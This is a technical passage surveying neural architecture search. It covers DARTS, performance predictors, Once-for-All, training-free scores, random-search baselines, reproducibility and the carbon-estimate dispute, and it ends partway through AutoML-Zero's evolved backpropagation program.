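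The goal is the two-level objective that White and colleagues state for all architecture searches, with the α values in place of the architecture. The search minimizes the validation loss L_val(w\*(α), α), and finding the fully trained weights w\*(α) exactly would mean training the whole network again after every small change to α. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced w\*(α) with the result of a single training step from the current weights:

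w\*(α) ≈ w − ξ × (gradient of L_train with respect to w)

The number ξ is the step size. The program updates α using this estimate, updates the weights on the training data, and repeats.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy problem that has one weight, *w*, and one α. The training loss is (*w* − α)², so the best weight always equals α. The validation loss is α*w* − 2α + 1. If *w* follows α, this becomes (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. Setting ξ to zero treats *w* as fixed when α is updated. α then keeps rising as long as *w* is below 2 and settles at α = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. The one-step estimate includes the effect of α on *w* and can reach α = 1. In the real experiments, setting ξ to zero was faster but gave worse networks.

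When the search ends, the program keeps the strongest operation at each connection and the two strongest inputs to each node. It discards the weights and trains the resulting network from scratch. Because the outcome depends on the random starting weights, Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, briefly trained each resulting cell separately, and chose the best one.

This last step is a weak point because the search improves a blended network but returns an unblended one. Xie and colleagues describe a common failure called performance collapse, in which DARTS fills the cell with skip connections. These pass their input on unchanged and have no weights to train. They help the blended network learn quickly, but a network made mostly of skip connections can't compute much. Remedies include limiting the number of skip connections and stopping the search early. DARTS also needs a lot of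 memory because it runs every operation at once.

### Predictors, and evolution inside one network

A *performance predictor* is a statistical model that estimates a network's accuracy from a description of its layout. Researchers fully train some architectures, record their accuracies, and fit the model to these results. The predictor can then score each new candidate with almost no computation. Because a search only needs candidates ranked in the right order, researchers train some predictors on pairs of networks and penalize them for ranking the worse one higher.

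Producing the training examples takes most of the compute a predictor needs. Studies that Xie and colleagues compare commonly use 424 examples, which would take about 67 GPU-days if each candidate needed as much compute as AmoebaNet's did. With fewer examples, the predictor tends to overfit. It also needs retraining from scratch when the search space changes.

Once-for-All combines a predictor with weight sharing and uses evolution for the search. Cai and colleagues wanted networks for many different phones and chips, each with its own speed limit. Their space has five groups of layers. Each group has two, three or four layers, and each layer has three possible widths and three filter sizes, so there are nine versions of a layer and

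(9² + 9³ + 9⁴)⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹

architectures. All of them share 7.7 million parameters.

To stop the architectures from interfering with one another, Cai and colleagues trained the largest network first and then added smaller ones in stages. They first allowed smaller filters, using the center of a 7×7 filter as the starting point for a 5×5 one, then fewer layers, and finally narrower layers that keep the most important channels. They wanted each smaller network to work as well as if it had been trained alone, so that it wouldn't need retraining after the search.

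They then measured the accuracy of 16,000 of these networks on 10,000 images and trained a predictor on the results. This took 40 GPU-hours, or nine seconds per network. For each device, an evolutionary search based on the AmoebaNet team's method looks for the network with the best predicted accuracy within the speed limit. The search takes almost no computing time. Most of the computing time went into training the shared network, about 1,200 GPU-hours, but that network serves any number of devices. Spread over 50 devices, the training takes about one GPU-day each. The best network for phones reached 80.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a record at that size.

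### Scores without training

The tests that need the least compute skip training. The program builds a network with random weights, passes one small batch of images through it, and computes a score from the values inside the network.

One such score compares which of the network's ReLUs are on, meaning they pass a positive number forward, for different images. If two images produce nearly the same pattern, the network will probably have trouble learning to tell them apart, so the score is higher when the patterns differ more. Other scores come from pruning research, where engineers estimate how much each weight matters so they can delete the least useful ones. Adding up these estimates gives a score for the whole network.

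These scores can only rank networks, not estimate their accuracy. RZ-NAS, which relies on them, needed 0.03 GPU-days, or about 43 minutes on one GPU. In principle, an evolutionary program can use these scores as its fitness, just as it can use a predictor's scores.

### How well do the cheap scores rank networks?

Xie and colleagues compared many of these shortcuts using *Kendall's tau*. To compute it, one takes every possible pair of networks and checks whether the cheap score puts the two in the right order:

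tau = 2 × (share of pairs in the right order) − 1

A perfect ranking has a tau of 1, and a random one averages 0. A tau of 0.6 means that 80 percent of the pairs are in the right order. The true order comes from benchmarks, which are collections of architectures whose accuracies other researchers have already measured. For most architectures in NAS-Bench-301, they estimated the accuracies with a predictor instead.

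| Shortcut | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on CIFAR-10 in place of a reduced ImageNet | | 0.83 | |
| Half of the normal training | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A quarter of the normal training | | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Predictor (NeuralPredictor) | 0.68 | 0.65 | |
| Predictor (HOP) | 0.81 | 0.90 | |
| Shared weights (OSNAS) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| No training (ReLU patterns) | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
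| No training (size of the gradients) | −0.28 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Testing networks on an easier data set ranks about nine in ten pairs of networks correctly. Sharing weights between networks ranks 72 to 87 percent of pairs correctly. Giving each network half its normal training isn't clearly more accurate than sharing weights, and it saves far less computation. The best predictor ranks networks most accurately, but only after researchers have fully trained several hundred of them. The accuracy of scores computed without training varies most between benchmarks. The score based on gradient size would have done better on NAS-Bench-101 with its ranking reversed. Xie and colleagues cite work showing that scores borrowed from pruning don't even beat ranking networks by size.

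DARTS has no entry because it never scores architectures one by one. The other figures come from different papers, and the benchmarks are much smaller and simpler than the spaces people search in practice. NAS-Bench-201, for example, contains only 15,625 architectures. Tau also penalizes misordering two bad networks as much as misordering the two best, but a search mostly needs to rank the best networks correctly. Their accuracies can be very close, so a score that orders most pairs correctly may still rank them poorly.

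### Cheaper tests or better searching?

Liu and colleagues attribute the small amount of compute DARTS needs to gradient descent. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives much the same explanation: searches with evolution or reinforcement learning often took thousands of GPU-days, and the continuous formulation made efficient search possible. Xie and colleagues reject this account, arguing that DARTS needs little compute because it shares weights, and that all search methods need about the same amount if they test candidates in the same way.

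The published costs support Xie and colleagues' explanation. ENAS uses reinforcement learning, like the most expensive search in the table, but with shared weights it cost less than DARTS. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) also describes the DARTS supernet as a weight-sharing model. NASNet and AmoebaNet used different search methods but similar tests, and their costs per candidate were similar, at 2.4 GPU-hours for NASNet and 3.8 on older processors for AmoebaNet. Gradient descent may still have helped DARTS find a good cell, but it can't explain the saving, because ENAS also achieved it without gradient descent.

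Evolutionary search can therefore also run on little compute. The AmoebaNet paper pointed out that most of the shortcuts known at the time would work with evolution, and Once-for-All later used two of them. EvoTreeNAD instead trains every candidate separately, as AmoebaNet did. Its most accurate network came from a run that tested 300 candidates in 0.63 GPU-days, or about three minutes each. It tested 67 times fewer candidates than AmoebaNet and used 75 times less GPU time on each, so the whole search took 5,000 times less. EvoTreeNAD needed so few candidates partly because language models proposed the changes. In the other low-compute searches, nearly all of the saving came from using less GPU time to test each candidate.

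### What the GPU-days leave out

Faster hardware explains part of the fall. AmoebaNet's search ran on Nvidia K40 GPUs, while EvoTreeNAD's ran on an A100, which is several generations newer. By Nvidia's figures, an A100 can do four to five times as many operations per second at standard precision, and many more at the lower precision that networks often use. Adjusting for this reduces the 5,000-fold difference in GPU-days between the two searches to about 1,000-fold or less. The comparison between ENAS and NASNet is fairer because both used GPUs of the same generation.

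The figure of 3,150 GPU-days covers one run. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* describes five evolution runs, and AmoebaNet-A was the best network from all five, so finding it took 15,750 GPU-days. The comparison also included five runs each of reinforcement learning and random search, which brought the total to about 47,000 GPU-days, excluding the earlier runs used to tune the methods.

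When searches needed a lot of computing, training the final network was a small part of the total. For AmoebaNet, fully training the 20 finalists from one run took perhaps a tenth as much computing as the run itself. For DARTS, the search took 4 GPU-days, choosing among the four cells took 1, and training the winner took another 1.5. The ENAS search took less than a third as much GPU time as training that one DARTS network. When a search takes so little computing, reducing it further hardly changes the total.

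EvoTreeNAD's figure counts only time on the A100 that trained the candidates. One of its language models ran on two more GPUs, and the other ran on Microsoft's cloud service, which cost less than a dollar per 100 candidates. If the two extra GPUs were busy throughout, the figure would be closer to 1.9 GPU-days. Neither figure includes the computing used to train the language models.

ENAS and DARTS both searched for cells, a format that Zoph and colleagues had designed by studying successful networks and had tested in a search of 2,000 GPU-days. DARTS also copied its basic layout and many of its settings from NASNet, AmoebaNet and the search that produced PNASNet-5. A half-day search in such a space therefore depends on thousands of GPU-days of earlier searches by other people. People also devised the shortcuts, by noticing that the old searches threw away useful weights and working out how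 to reuse them. The search programs could not have discovered this, because they could not change the procedure for testing candidates.

### The dispute over energy use

The most widely repeated estimate of carbon emissions from architecture search was wrong by a factor of 88. The estimate was for the search that produced the Evolved Transformer, a language network that Google researchers found by evolutionary search in 2019. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that this search had caused emissions equal to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars emit over their lifetimes, including the fuel.

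*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the actual figure at 3.2 tonnes. Most of the difference came from a misunderstanding about the proxy task. Google had published the total number of training steps in the search, and Strubell's team multiplied it by the time that one step takes in the full-size network. But the search had trained much smaller networks, whose steps are far quicker. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of about five arose because Strubell's team had assumed ordinary GPUs in an average American data center, while Google had used its own more efficient chips in one of its more efficient data centers.

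Patterson's team included all three researchers who created the Evolved Transformer, and outsiders can't check Google's internal records. But the larger correction follows from the size of the networks in the search, not from those records. Even with average equipment, the emissions would have been about 15 tonnes.

By then the comparison with five cars had spread widely. Cai and colleagues used it in the abstract of their 2019 paper to illustrate the carbon emissions from designing networks for phones, although it described a single search for a language network at Google. The AmoebaNet search is a better guide to how much energy an expensive search for an image network used. A K40 draws at most 235 watts, so the 450 GPUs used at most about 18 megawatt-hours in a week, somewhat less than two average American homes use in a year.

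## How much of the gain came from the search, and how much from the people who set it up?

By 2019 many research groups could run an architecture search in a few GPU-days, and new papers kept reporting lower error rates. Each rate depended on the search space, the recipe for training the final network, and the architecture the program chose. To measure how much the program's choice mattered, several teams replaced it with random choices and kept everything else the same.

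### Random search with the same shortcuts

Random search had looked weak in earlier papers partly because it had so few attempts. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, note that the ENAS team had tried one random architecture and the DARTS team 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a larger budget and added early stopping, a common shortcut. Their program trained each random architecture for one pass through the images, then gave the best quarter four times as much training, the best quarter of those four times as much again, and so on up to 300 passes. It tried more than 700 architectures in 9 GPU-days.

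A second version shares weights as ENAS does, but picks every architecture at random instead of using a controller. It scores 5,000 random architectures with the shared weights and keeps the best.

The table gives errors on CIFAR-10. Most averages are over ten training runs of the same final network, each with a different *seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights.

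| Method | Average error | Best or only run | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 24 architectures | 3.29% | | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 2.85% | 9 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 2.71% | 9.7 |
| ENAS, published result | | 2.89% | 0.5 (search only) |
| DARTS, new run | 2.78% | 2.62% | 10 |

With early stopping, random search reached an error of 2.85 percent, just below the 2.89 percent published for ENAS. The comparison favors random search, because 2.85 was the best of ten runs and the ENAS search used far less GPU time. DARTS still beat random search by 0.25 points with roughly the same compute, but that is only about half the 0.53-point lead that the DARTS paper had reported over its own random baseline.

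With shared weights, random search came closer still. Its average error of 2.85 percent came from the best of six complete searches, but the average across all six was 2.92 percent. Human tuning made a larger difference than the search method. As Li and Talwalkar adjusted the settings for training the shared weights, the average error of the networks they found fell from 3.45 to 3.03 percent.

The results were similar for language. On a standard collection of newspaper text, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS. Repeating the random search with new seeds gave 56.5, so DARTS could easily have come out ahead.

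### Why nobody could repeat the results exactly

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods published at three leading machine learning conferences since 2018. Repeating a result exactly requires the code for the search, the code for training the final network, the random seeds, and a record of any extra tuning. Six papers came with both kinds of code, but none of the 12 came with the seeds, so none was exactly reproducible.

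That doesn't make the results false. The new run of DARTS came within 0.02 points of the published average. The ENAS result on the newspaper text was harder to reproduce. Its paper reports a perplexity of 56.3, which Li and Talwalkar could not match even with the published architecture and code. The DARTS team had also got a worse score, 58.6.

Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, complain that many papers avoid comparisons with random sampling and random search, and urge researchers to include both. Reporting has improved since then, but unevenly. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) includes a completed best-practice checklist, which has "yes" marked for comparing against random search, repeating runs and reporting seeds. The evolutionary search in *LESS* (2026) was run with 16 independent seeds and later replicated with eight more. But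 the main results in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* come from one run per task. On one task, involving images projected onto a sphere, that run had an error of 38.7 percent, while ten runs averaged 45.2 percent.

### Searched architectures against average ones

Random search still involves selection. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, used an easier test, the random sampling baseline, which doesn't. They took eight search methods and five sets of images. For each pairing they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained all sixteen with the method's own recipe. They then computed

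relative improvement = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and Acc_r that of the random ones. Both groups share a search space and a recipe, so the difference comes from the search.

Suppose the random architectures average 97.0 percent accuracy and the searched ones 97.3. The relative improvement is 100 × 0.3 / 97.0, or about 0.31 percent, close to what DARTS achieved on CIFAR-10. This formula makes progress on easy tasks look small, since the same gain removes a tenth of the errors.

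| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sports | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGANET (evolution) | −0.48 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| DARTS | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| ENAS | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Average of all eight methods | 0.27 | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

In 13 of the 40 cases, the searched architectures were worse than random ones. The average improvement over all 40 was 0.14 percent.

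NSGANET, the only evolutionary method of the eight, did best overall, with an average improvement of 0.96 percent. It evolves a population of 40 architectures for 30 generations and trains each candidate for 20 passes through the data, without sharing weights. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than random sampling. NSGANET selects for low computation as well as accuracy, which may have reduced its accuracy there. Its lead over the other methods is weak evidence for evolution, because each figure compares only eight searched networks with eight random ones, and the methods differ in many ways besides how they search. Yang and colleagues also left out any search that took more than 4 GPU-days, so the test doesn't cover searches as large as AmoebaNet's.

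### Training recipes and seeds

Yang and colleagues noticed that the random baselines of different methods differed from each other by more than the searches improved on them. They suspected that the training recipes caused this, so they examined the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10. They trained 214 random architectures with the standard DARTS recipe, and accuracy ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 percent. They also trained eight random architectures with a range of recipes, from a plain one to one with every popular refinement.

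| What changed | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training recipe, from simplest to most elaborate | over 3 points |
| Architecture, from worst to best of 214 random ones | 1.38 points |
| Search instead of random sampling, best of eight methods | 0.69 points |
| Set of operations, from the usual one to a deliberately inefficient one | 0.18 points |
| Seed, with the same architecture and recipe | 0.13 points on average, 0.39 at most |

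The elaborate recipe included 1,500 passes through the data instead of 600, cutout, and automatically chosen distortions of the training images. It also widened the layers, so it changed the network as well as its training. With this recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15 percent, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. A record accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a search method works.

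The inefficient set of operations consisted mostly of plain convolutions with grids of up to 11×11, yet using it barely reduced accuracy. Yang and colleagues concluded that the layout people had fixed by hand mattered more than the operations the search chose.

Seeds matter because the architectures are so similar in accuracy. The 214 accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, while retraining the same architecture with a new seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. If one architecture scores 97.10 percent and another 97.00, a new seed can easily reverse their order. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48, so about one pair in four switched order. Changing the number of cells also moved architectures by up to 18 places in the ranking of 32, so methods that search with eight cells and build the final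 network with 20 may not choose the architecture that works best at the final size.

The choice of architecture still matters under a better training recipe if the recipe helps every architecture about equally. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) tested this on small networks for which they could try every combination of architecture and training settings. They ranked the architectures once under shared settings and once with the best settings for each. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 and agreed especially well on the best architectures.

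Newer work suggests that architecture matters more on tasks for which nobody has spent years perfecting a search space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, a language model proposed an architecture for each of six varied tasks. The researchers then compared 160 trials of tuning only the training recipe with 160 trials of changing both the recipe and the architecture. Changing both worked far better on five of the six tasks. On a task that involves counting the kinds of object in an image, for example, tuning the recipe cut the error from 69.6 to 57.2 percent, while changing both cut it to 11.2 percent.

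The training recipe still mattered a lot. When the team retrained their final network for that task with an older, fixed recipe, its error rose from 8.5 to 18.0 percent. An earlier evolutionary search that used the older recipe had reached 37.2 percent, so about two thirds of the improvement from 37.2 to 8.5 percent came from the architecture and the rest from the recipe.

### Why random search does well when good designs are common

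The fraction of a search space that meets a given standard is its *solution density*. In the DARTS space the density is high even when the standard is matching the DARTS network. That network's published average accuracy was 97.24 percent, less than one standard deviation above the average of the 214 random architectures. If those accuracies follow a bell curve, almost one random architecture in five is at least as accurate. Some of them will have scored that high only because of a lucky random seed, but differences between seeds can't explain most of the spread in accuracy.

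If the density is *p*, the chance that *n* random draws include at least one good architecture is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 18 percent of the architectures in a search space are good, 15 random draws give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 50,000 is good, the same chance takes about 150,000 draws. A better search method could save at most about a dozen trials in the first case, but nearly all of them in the second.

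A high density arises partly because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices, as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* explains. Suppose an architecture has 40 choices with eight options each, and only three of the choices matter. One random architecture in 512 (8³) has all three right, so about 1,500 draws will very probably include one. If all 40 mattered equally, random search would need around 10³⁶ draws. Evolution could still make progress by getting one choice right at a time.

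### Fair tests that evolution won

Evolution has beaten random search under controlled conditions. The largest such comparison is in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. Li and Talwalkar object that its random search lacked early stopping, which would have made it much faster. But evolution could have used early stopping too, so the test was fair to both methods even if neither was at its best. In a smaller test, *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025) compared the two inside a supernet for classifying images of diseased tissue. Evolution consistently won when it started from a deliberately varied population, though random search remained a strong baseline.

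The most thorough evidence comes from search spaces small enough to test completely. Ying and colleagues trained all 423,000 distinct cells that can be built from up to five operations of three types, with at most nine connections. They trained each cell three times at each of four training lengths, which produced more than 5 million trained networks and took over 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. A search program can look up a candidate's accuracy in the resulting table instead of training it, so researchers can repeat a search hundreds of times with almost no computation, and luck affects the results much less.

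Ying and colleagues ran several search methods 500 times each. Aging evolution overtook random search after about 25 architectures, reached random search's final accuracy in a fifth of the time, and kept improving. It was one of the three best methods, while reinforcement learning improved much more slowly.

The table also shows why mutation helped. A random draw finds the best cell, or one of the 11 statistically tied with it, only about once in 50,000 tries. But cells within about six changes of each other tend to have similar accuracy, and more than a third of the space lies within six changes of one of these top cells. A program that moves toward better neighbors therefore has a good chance of reaching one.

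In *Accuracy Prediction with Non-neural Model for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), which uses the same table, evolution needed about a third as many samples as random search to find the best cell. A search with a simple statistical predictor needed an eighth as many as evolution.

Those are gains in speed, and the possible gain in accuracy was small. Most cells in the table score above 90 percent, and the best scores 94.32. A cell modeled on ResNet, a well-known human design, scores 93.12 with the same training, so even a perfect search could improve on it by only 1.2 points.

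Other tables are smaller. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers three image datasets, but White and colleagues count only 6,466 distinct architectures in it. A few hundred random draws cover a noticeable part of such a space, so it is a poor test of the advantages of a better search method.

### Does the search matter more on ImageNet?

CIFAR-10 may be too easy to separate good architectures from average ones. Panda, Merler and colleagues (2020), in *NASTransfer*, tested four search methods in the DARTS space and trained the resulting networks on much larger image datasets. The accuracies of 30 random architectures spread further apart as the task became larger and harder, which leaves more for a search to gain. On ImageNet, architectures found by searching on CIFAR-10 did between 16 percent worse and 6 percent better than random ones. Refinements to the training recipe had helped on small datasets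 but gave no consistent benefit on large ones.

Panda and colleagues concluded that the choice of search method matters more at this scale. Their own check on seeds weakens that conclusion. They trained the same networks on ImageNet again, changing only the seed:

| Architectures from | Accuracy, first seed | Accuracy, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 71.58% | 72.01% |
| NSGANET (evolution) | 69.86% | 69.27% |
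| NAO | 68.24% | 64.52% |
| ENAS | 56.58% | 72.69% |
| Random sampling | 70.45% | 71.35% |

ENAS went from last place to first. Its 16 percent deficit came from the first seed, so it reflects an unlucky training run more than a bad architecture. The baseline is also uncertain. The published relative improvements imply that random architectures averaged about 67.6 percent, well below the 70.45 percent in the seed comparison. If the higher figure is the baseline, only DARTS beats random sampling with the first seed, by 1.6 percent, and the evolved architectures fall slightly behind. The wider spread among random architectures is good evidence that search has more room to improve results on ImageNet, but not that these searches achieved that improvement.

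### A good search space is an achievement too

For someone who just wants an accurate network, it hardly matters whether the gain came from the search or the search space. If random search works because people built a space full of good designs, they have solved much of the problem, and everyone can reuse that space. But such a space can exclude important designs, as the NASNet space excluded self-attention.

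Einspace, a search space from 2024, is much less restrictive. Its architectures are built from basic operations, and far more of them are bad than good. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* compiles published results from einspace and older spaces on seven unusual tasks, shown in the table as error rates. Each einspace search tried 1,000 architectures, or 500 if it started from ResNet-18, a small version of ResNet.

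| Task | Random sampling, einspace | Random search, einspace | Evolution from scratch, einspace | ResNet-18 | Evolution from ResNet-18, einspace | Random search, DARTS space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three digits | 89.9% | 33.0% | 16.1% | 6.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Multiplying three digits | 81.1% | 33.9% | 6.3% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Identifying a language | 64.7% | 13.0% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 3.2% | 9.9% |
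| Counting kinds of object | 74.8% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 52.9% | 39.4% | 9.3% |
| Identifying an author | 80.3% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Identifying a country | 75.7% | 30.9% | 39.6% | 9.9% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Predicting a chess result | 55.2% | 38.5% | 40.5% | 40.7% | 39.7% | 40.8% |
| Average | 74.5% | 39.8% | 35.3% | 26.2% | 19.9% | 17.6% |

Selection helped greatly in einspace, where random search had about half the average error of random sampling. Inheritance helped less reliably, as evolution from scratch beat random search on three tasks, tied on one and lost on three. A thousand trials were too few for either method to match ResNet-18 on most of the tasks.

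Random search in the DARTS space did better on average than any of the einspace searches. Its average error of 17.6 percent equaled that of PC-DARTS, a later version of DARTS. This repeats Li and Talwalkar's finding, this time on tasks that the designers of the DARTS space never considered. The studies used different training recipes, which may explain some of the gap between the two spaces.

In einspace, evolution did best when it started from ResNet-18. It improved on that network on all seven tasks and cut the average error from 26.2 to 19.9 percent. Random mutation and selection could improve a good human design without any theory of why it worked, but they usually could not produce an equally good one from scratch.

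## How did AutoML-Zero rediscover gradient descent from basic operations?

In einspace, as in the older search spaces, the search chose only the architecture, and gradient descent set the weights. In AutoML-Zero, each candidate was a program that had to set its own weights, using operations that did not include gradients. Researchers had begun evolving learning rules thirty years earlier, and the limits they ran into explain much of AutoML-Zero's design.

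### Learning rules that evolved in the 1990s

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved rules for training the simplest kind of neural network, with one layer of weights between the inputs and the output. Each candidate rule was a formula for changing a weight after a training example. The formula combined up to ten terms: the weight itself, its input *a*, the network's output *o*, the correct answer *t*, and the six products of any two of these. A string of 35 bits set the terms' coefficients and an overall scale.

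Engineers already had a good rule for such networks, the *delta rule*:

change in weight = learning rate × a × (t − o)

If the output is too low, the rule raises the weights of the inputs that are on. For a single layer, this is a form of gradient descent.

Each run kept 40 candidates for 1,000 generations and scored them on 20 small tasks, such as detecting whether the fifth input is on. A rule that learns nothing scores 50 percent. The starting rules scored between 40 and 60 percent, and the best rules from ten runs averaged 92.3 percent. About one run in five found the delta rule, which scored around 98 percent with a good learning rate. Random search would probably have missed it. Of the 2³⁵ possible strings, 23,040 encode the delta rule at some learning rate, or about one in 1.5 million. A random sample of 40,000 strings would therefore have only about a 3 percent chance of including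 one.

Chalmers also varied the number of tasks. Rules that evolved on a single task scored about 90 percent on it but only 53 percent on new tasks. When the task never changes, a rule with the answer built in can score as well as one that learns. Rules that evolved on about ten tasks did nearly as well on new tasks as on the old ones.

Chalmers acknowledged that the formula's ability to express the delta rule was no coincidence. Evolving backpropagation, which trains networks with several layers, would require either a much more complex encoding or one "rigged in advance" to include it.

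*Genetic programming* offered a way around this problem by evolving whole expressions instead of the coefficients of a fixed formula. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994), in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, used it to find a rule that beat backpropagation on their set of tasks. The rule resembled backpropagation with the slope of the activation function cubed. Radi and Poli, in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*, objected that the search was strongly biased toward rules of that kind because it had been given only the ingredients of backpropagation.

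Radi and Poli themselves searched for rules to train networks whose neurons are fully on or fully off. Backpropagation can't train these networks, because the slope of each neuron's output is zero almost everywhere. A run took about ten days of computing time, and the best rule succeeded in every attempt on five small problems. But for the hidden layers, the search could use a ready-made quantity, the next layer's errors sent back through the weights. Computing that quantity is the central step of backpropagation, so this search did not have to discover that step either.

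### Programs instead of formulas

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the formula with a short program made of three functions. *Setup* runs once and can create the starting weights. *Predict* receives an example, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes an answer. *Learn* then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory.

The memory has numbered slots of three types: scalars (single numbers), vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). Vector slot v0 holds the example, scalar slot s0 holds the correct answer, and the value in s1 after Predict runs is the prediction. Each instruction applies one operation and stores the result. For example, `s4 = s0 - s1` subtracts s1 from s0 and stores the result in s4.

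The team chose the 65 operations by imagining a school mathematics curriculum that stops just before calculus. The operations cover arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors and matrices, averages and random numbers, but not derivatives or concepts from machine learning. Some of them are still what a neural network needs. Taking the larger of zero and a number is a ReLU, a step function gives the slope of a ReLU, and multiplying a matrix by a vector computes a layer of weighted sums.

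The search software tests each program as follows:

1. It sets the memory to zero and runs Setup.
2. For each training example, it runs Predict and then Learn.
3. For each validation example, it runs only Predict and compares the prediction with the correct answer.
4. It repeats these steps on other tasks and uses the median score as the program's fitness.

Aging evolution, the method that found AmoebaNet-A, decides which programs to copy and which to remove. A mutation does one of three things:

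- It inserts a random instruction or removes one. Removal is twice as likely, which keeps programs from growing needlessly.
- It replaces all the instructions in one function with random ones.
- It changes one argument of an instruction, such as a memory slot or a constant.

Some mutations have no effect, such as adding an instruction whose result the program never uses. To avoid testing the same behavior twice, the software first runs each new program for ten training steps and ten validation steps and turns the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one of the 100,000 stored, the software reuses the old score. This made the search four times as fast. Stopping programs early when their accuracy fell below that of the top quarter of the population sped it up by another factor of five.

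The tasks were also very small, so one processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. Testing one AmoebaNet candidate had taken almost four hours on a GPU.

### How rare are programs that learn?

Real and colleagues measured what fraction of random programs were acceptable on a very easy task, linear regression, in which the correct answer is a fixed weighted sum of eight inputs. They called a program acceptable if its error was lower than that of a hand-written program that learns the weights by gradient descent. About one random program in 10⁷ was acceptable, compared with almost one random architecture in five in the DARTS space.

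If a fraction *p* of programs is acceptable, the expected number of random draws up to and including the first success is

1 × p + 2 × (1 − p)p + 3 × (1 − p)²p + … = 1/p

For linear regression, that is 10 million draws, or about 17 minutes on one core at 10,000 programs per second. The chance of finding nothing in 10 million draws is 37 percent, and reaching a 95 percent chance of success takes about 30 million.

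Even this density depended on the team's choice to include only the operations that the solution needs and to fix the length of each function to that of a known solution. Each extra instruction makes success much rarer. If a random instruction had one chance in 50 of being right, four in a row would be right about once in 6 million tries, and eight about once in 40 trillion.

According to Real and colleagues, acceptable programs for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹². Finding one by random draws would then take a trillion draws on average, or more than three years on one core.

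Evolution needed about a fifth as many programs as random search for linear regression, and its advantage grew as acceptable programs became rarer. Real and Liang (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, a post on Google's research blog, report that evolution can be tens of thousands of times faster than random search. A 10,000-fold advantage would reduce a trillion programs to 100 million, which would take less than three hours to test on one core.

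### Backpropagation in a restricted space

Random search found nothing once the answers were no longer simple weighted sums. To ensure that a solution existed, the team produced the correct answers with *teacher networks*, which were two-layer networks with random weights. The search had to find a program that could learn to imitate a teacher.

The team restricted this search to the operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent: three for Setup, three for Predict and eight for Learn. Predict had exactly three instructions and Learn exactly nine. The memory had four scalars, eight vectors and two matrices. Even with these limits, there are about 5 × 10³⁷ ways to write Predict and Learn, compared with 3 × 10²⁹ encodings in the NASNet space.

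When the search used a single teacher, it produced a program with the teacher's weights written in as constants. With as many as 100 teachers, no fixed set of weights could fit them all, and the search produced a program that learns the weights. Chalmers had seen the same change when he increased the number of tasks.

The evolved program is easier to follow next to the equations it approximates. Let *x* be the inputs, *W* the matrix of first-layer weights and *u* the vector of second-layer weights. The network computes

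h = Wx, r = max(0, h), p = u · r

Here *h* contains the weighted sums of the hidden neurons, *r* their activations after the ReLU, and *p* the prediction. If the correct answer is *y*, the error is e = y − p. Gradient descent on the loss ½e², with learning rate η, gives two updates:

u ← u + η e r

W ← W + η e (u ∘ g) xᵀ

The vector *g* has a 1 for each hidden neuron whose ReLU is on and a 0 for the others. The symbol ∘ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and multiplying the result by xᵀ gives a matrix with one entry for each pair of hidden neuron and input. Only the update of *W* requires backpropagation, because the error has to pass back through *u* and the ReLUs that are on.

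The table shows the complete program that Real and colleagues print.

| Function | Evolved instruction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | `m1 = gaussian(-1e-10, 9e-09)` | start *W* at random values very close to zero |
| | `s3 = 4.1` | set η |
| | `v4 = gaussian(-0.033, 0.01)` | start *u* at small random values |
| Predict | `v6 = dot(m1, v0)` | h = Wx |
| | `v7 = maximum(0, v6)` | r = max(0, h) |
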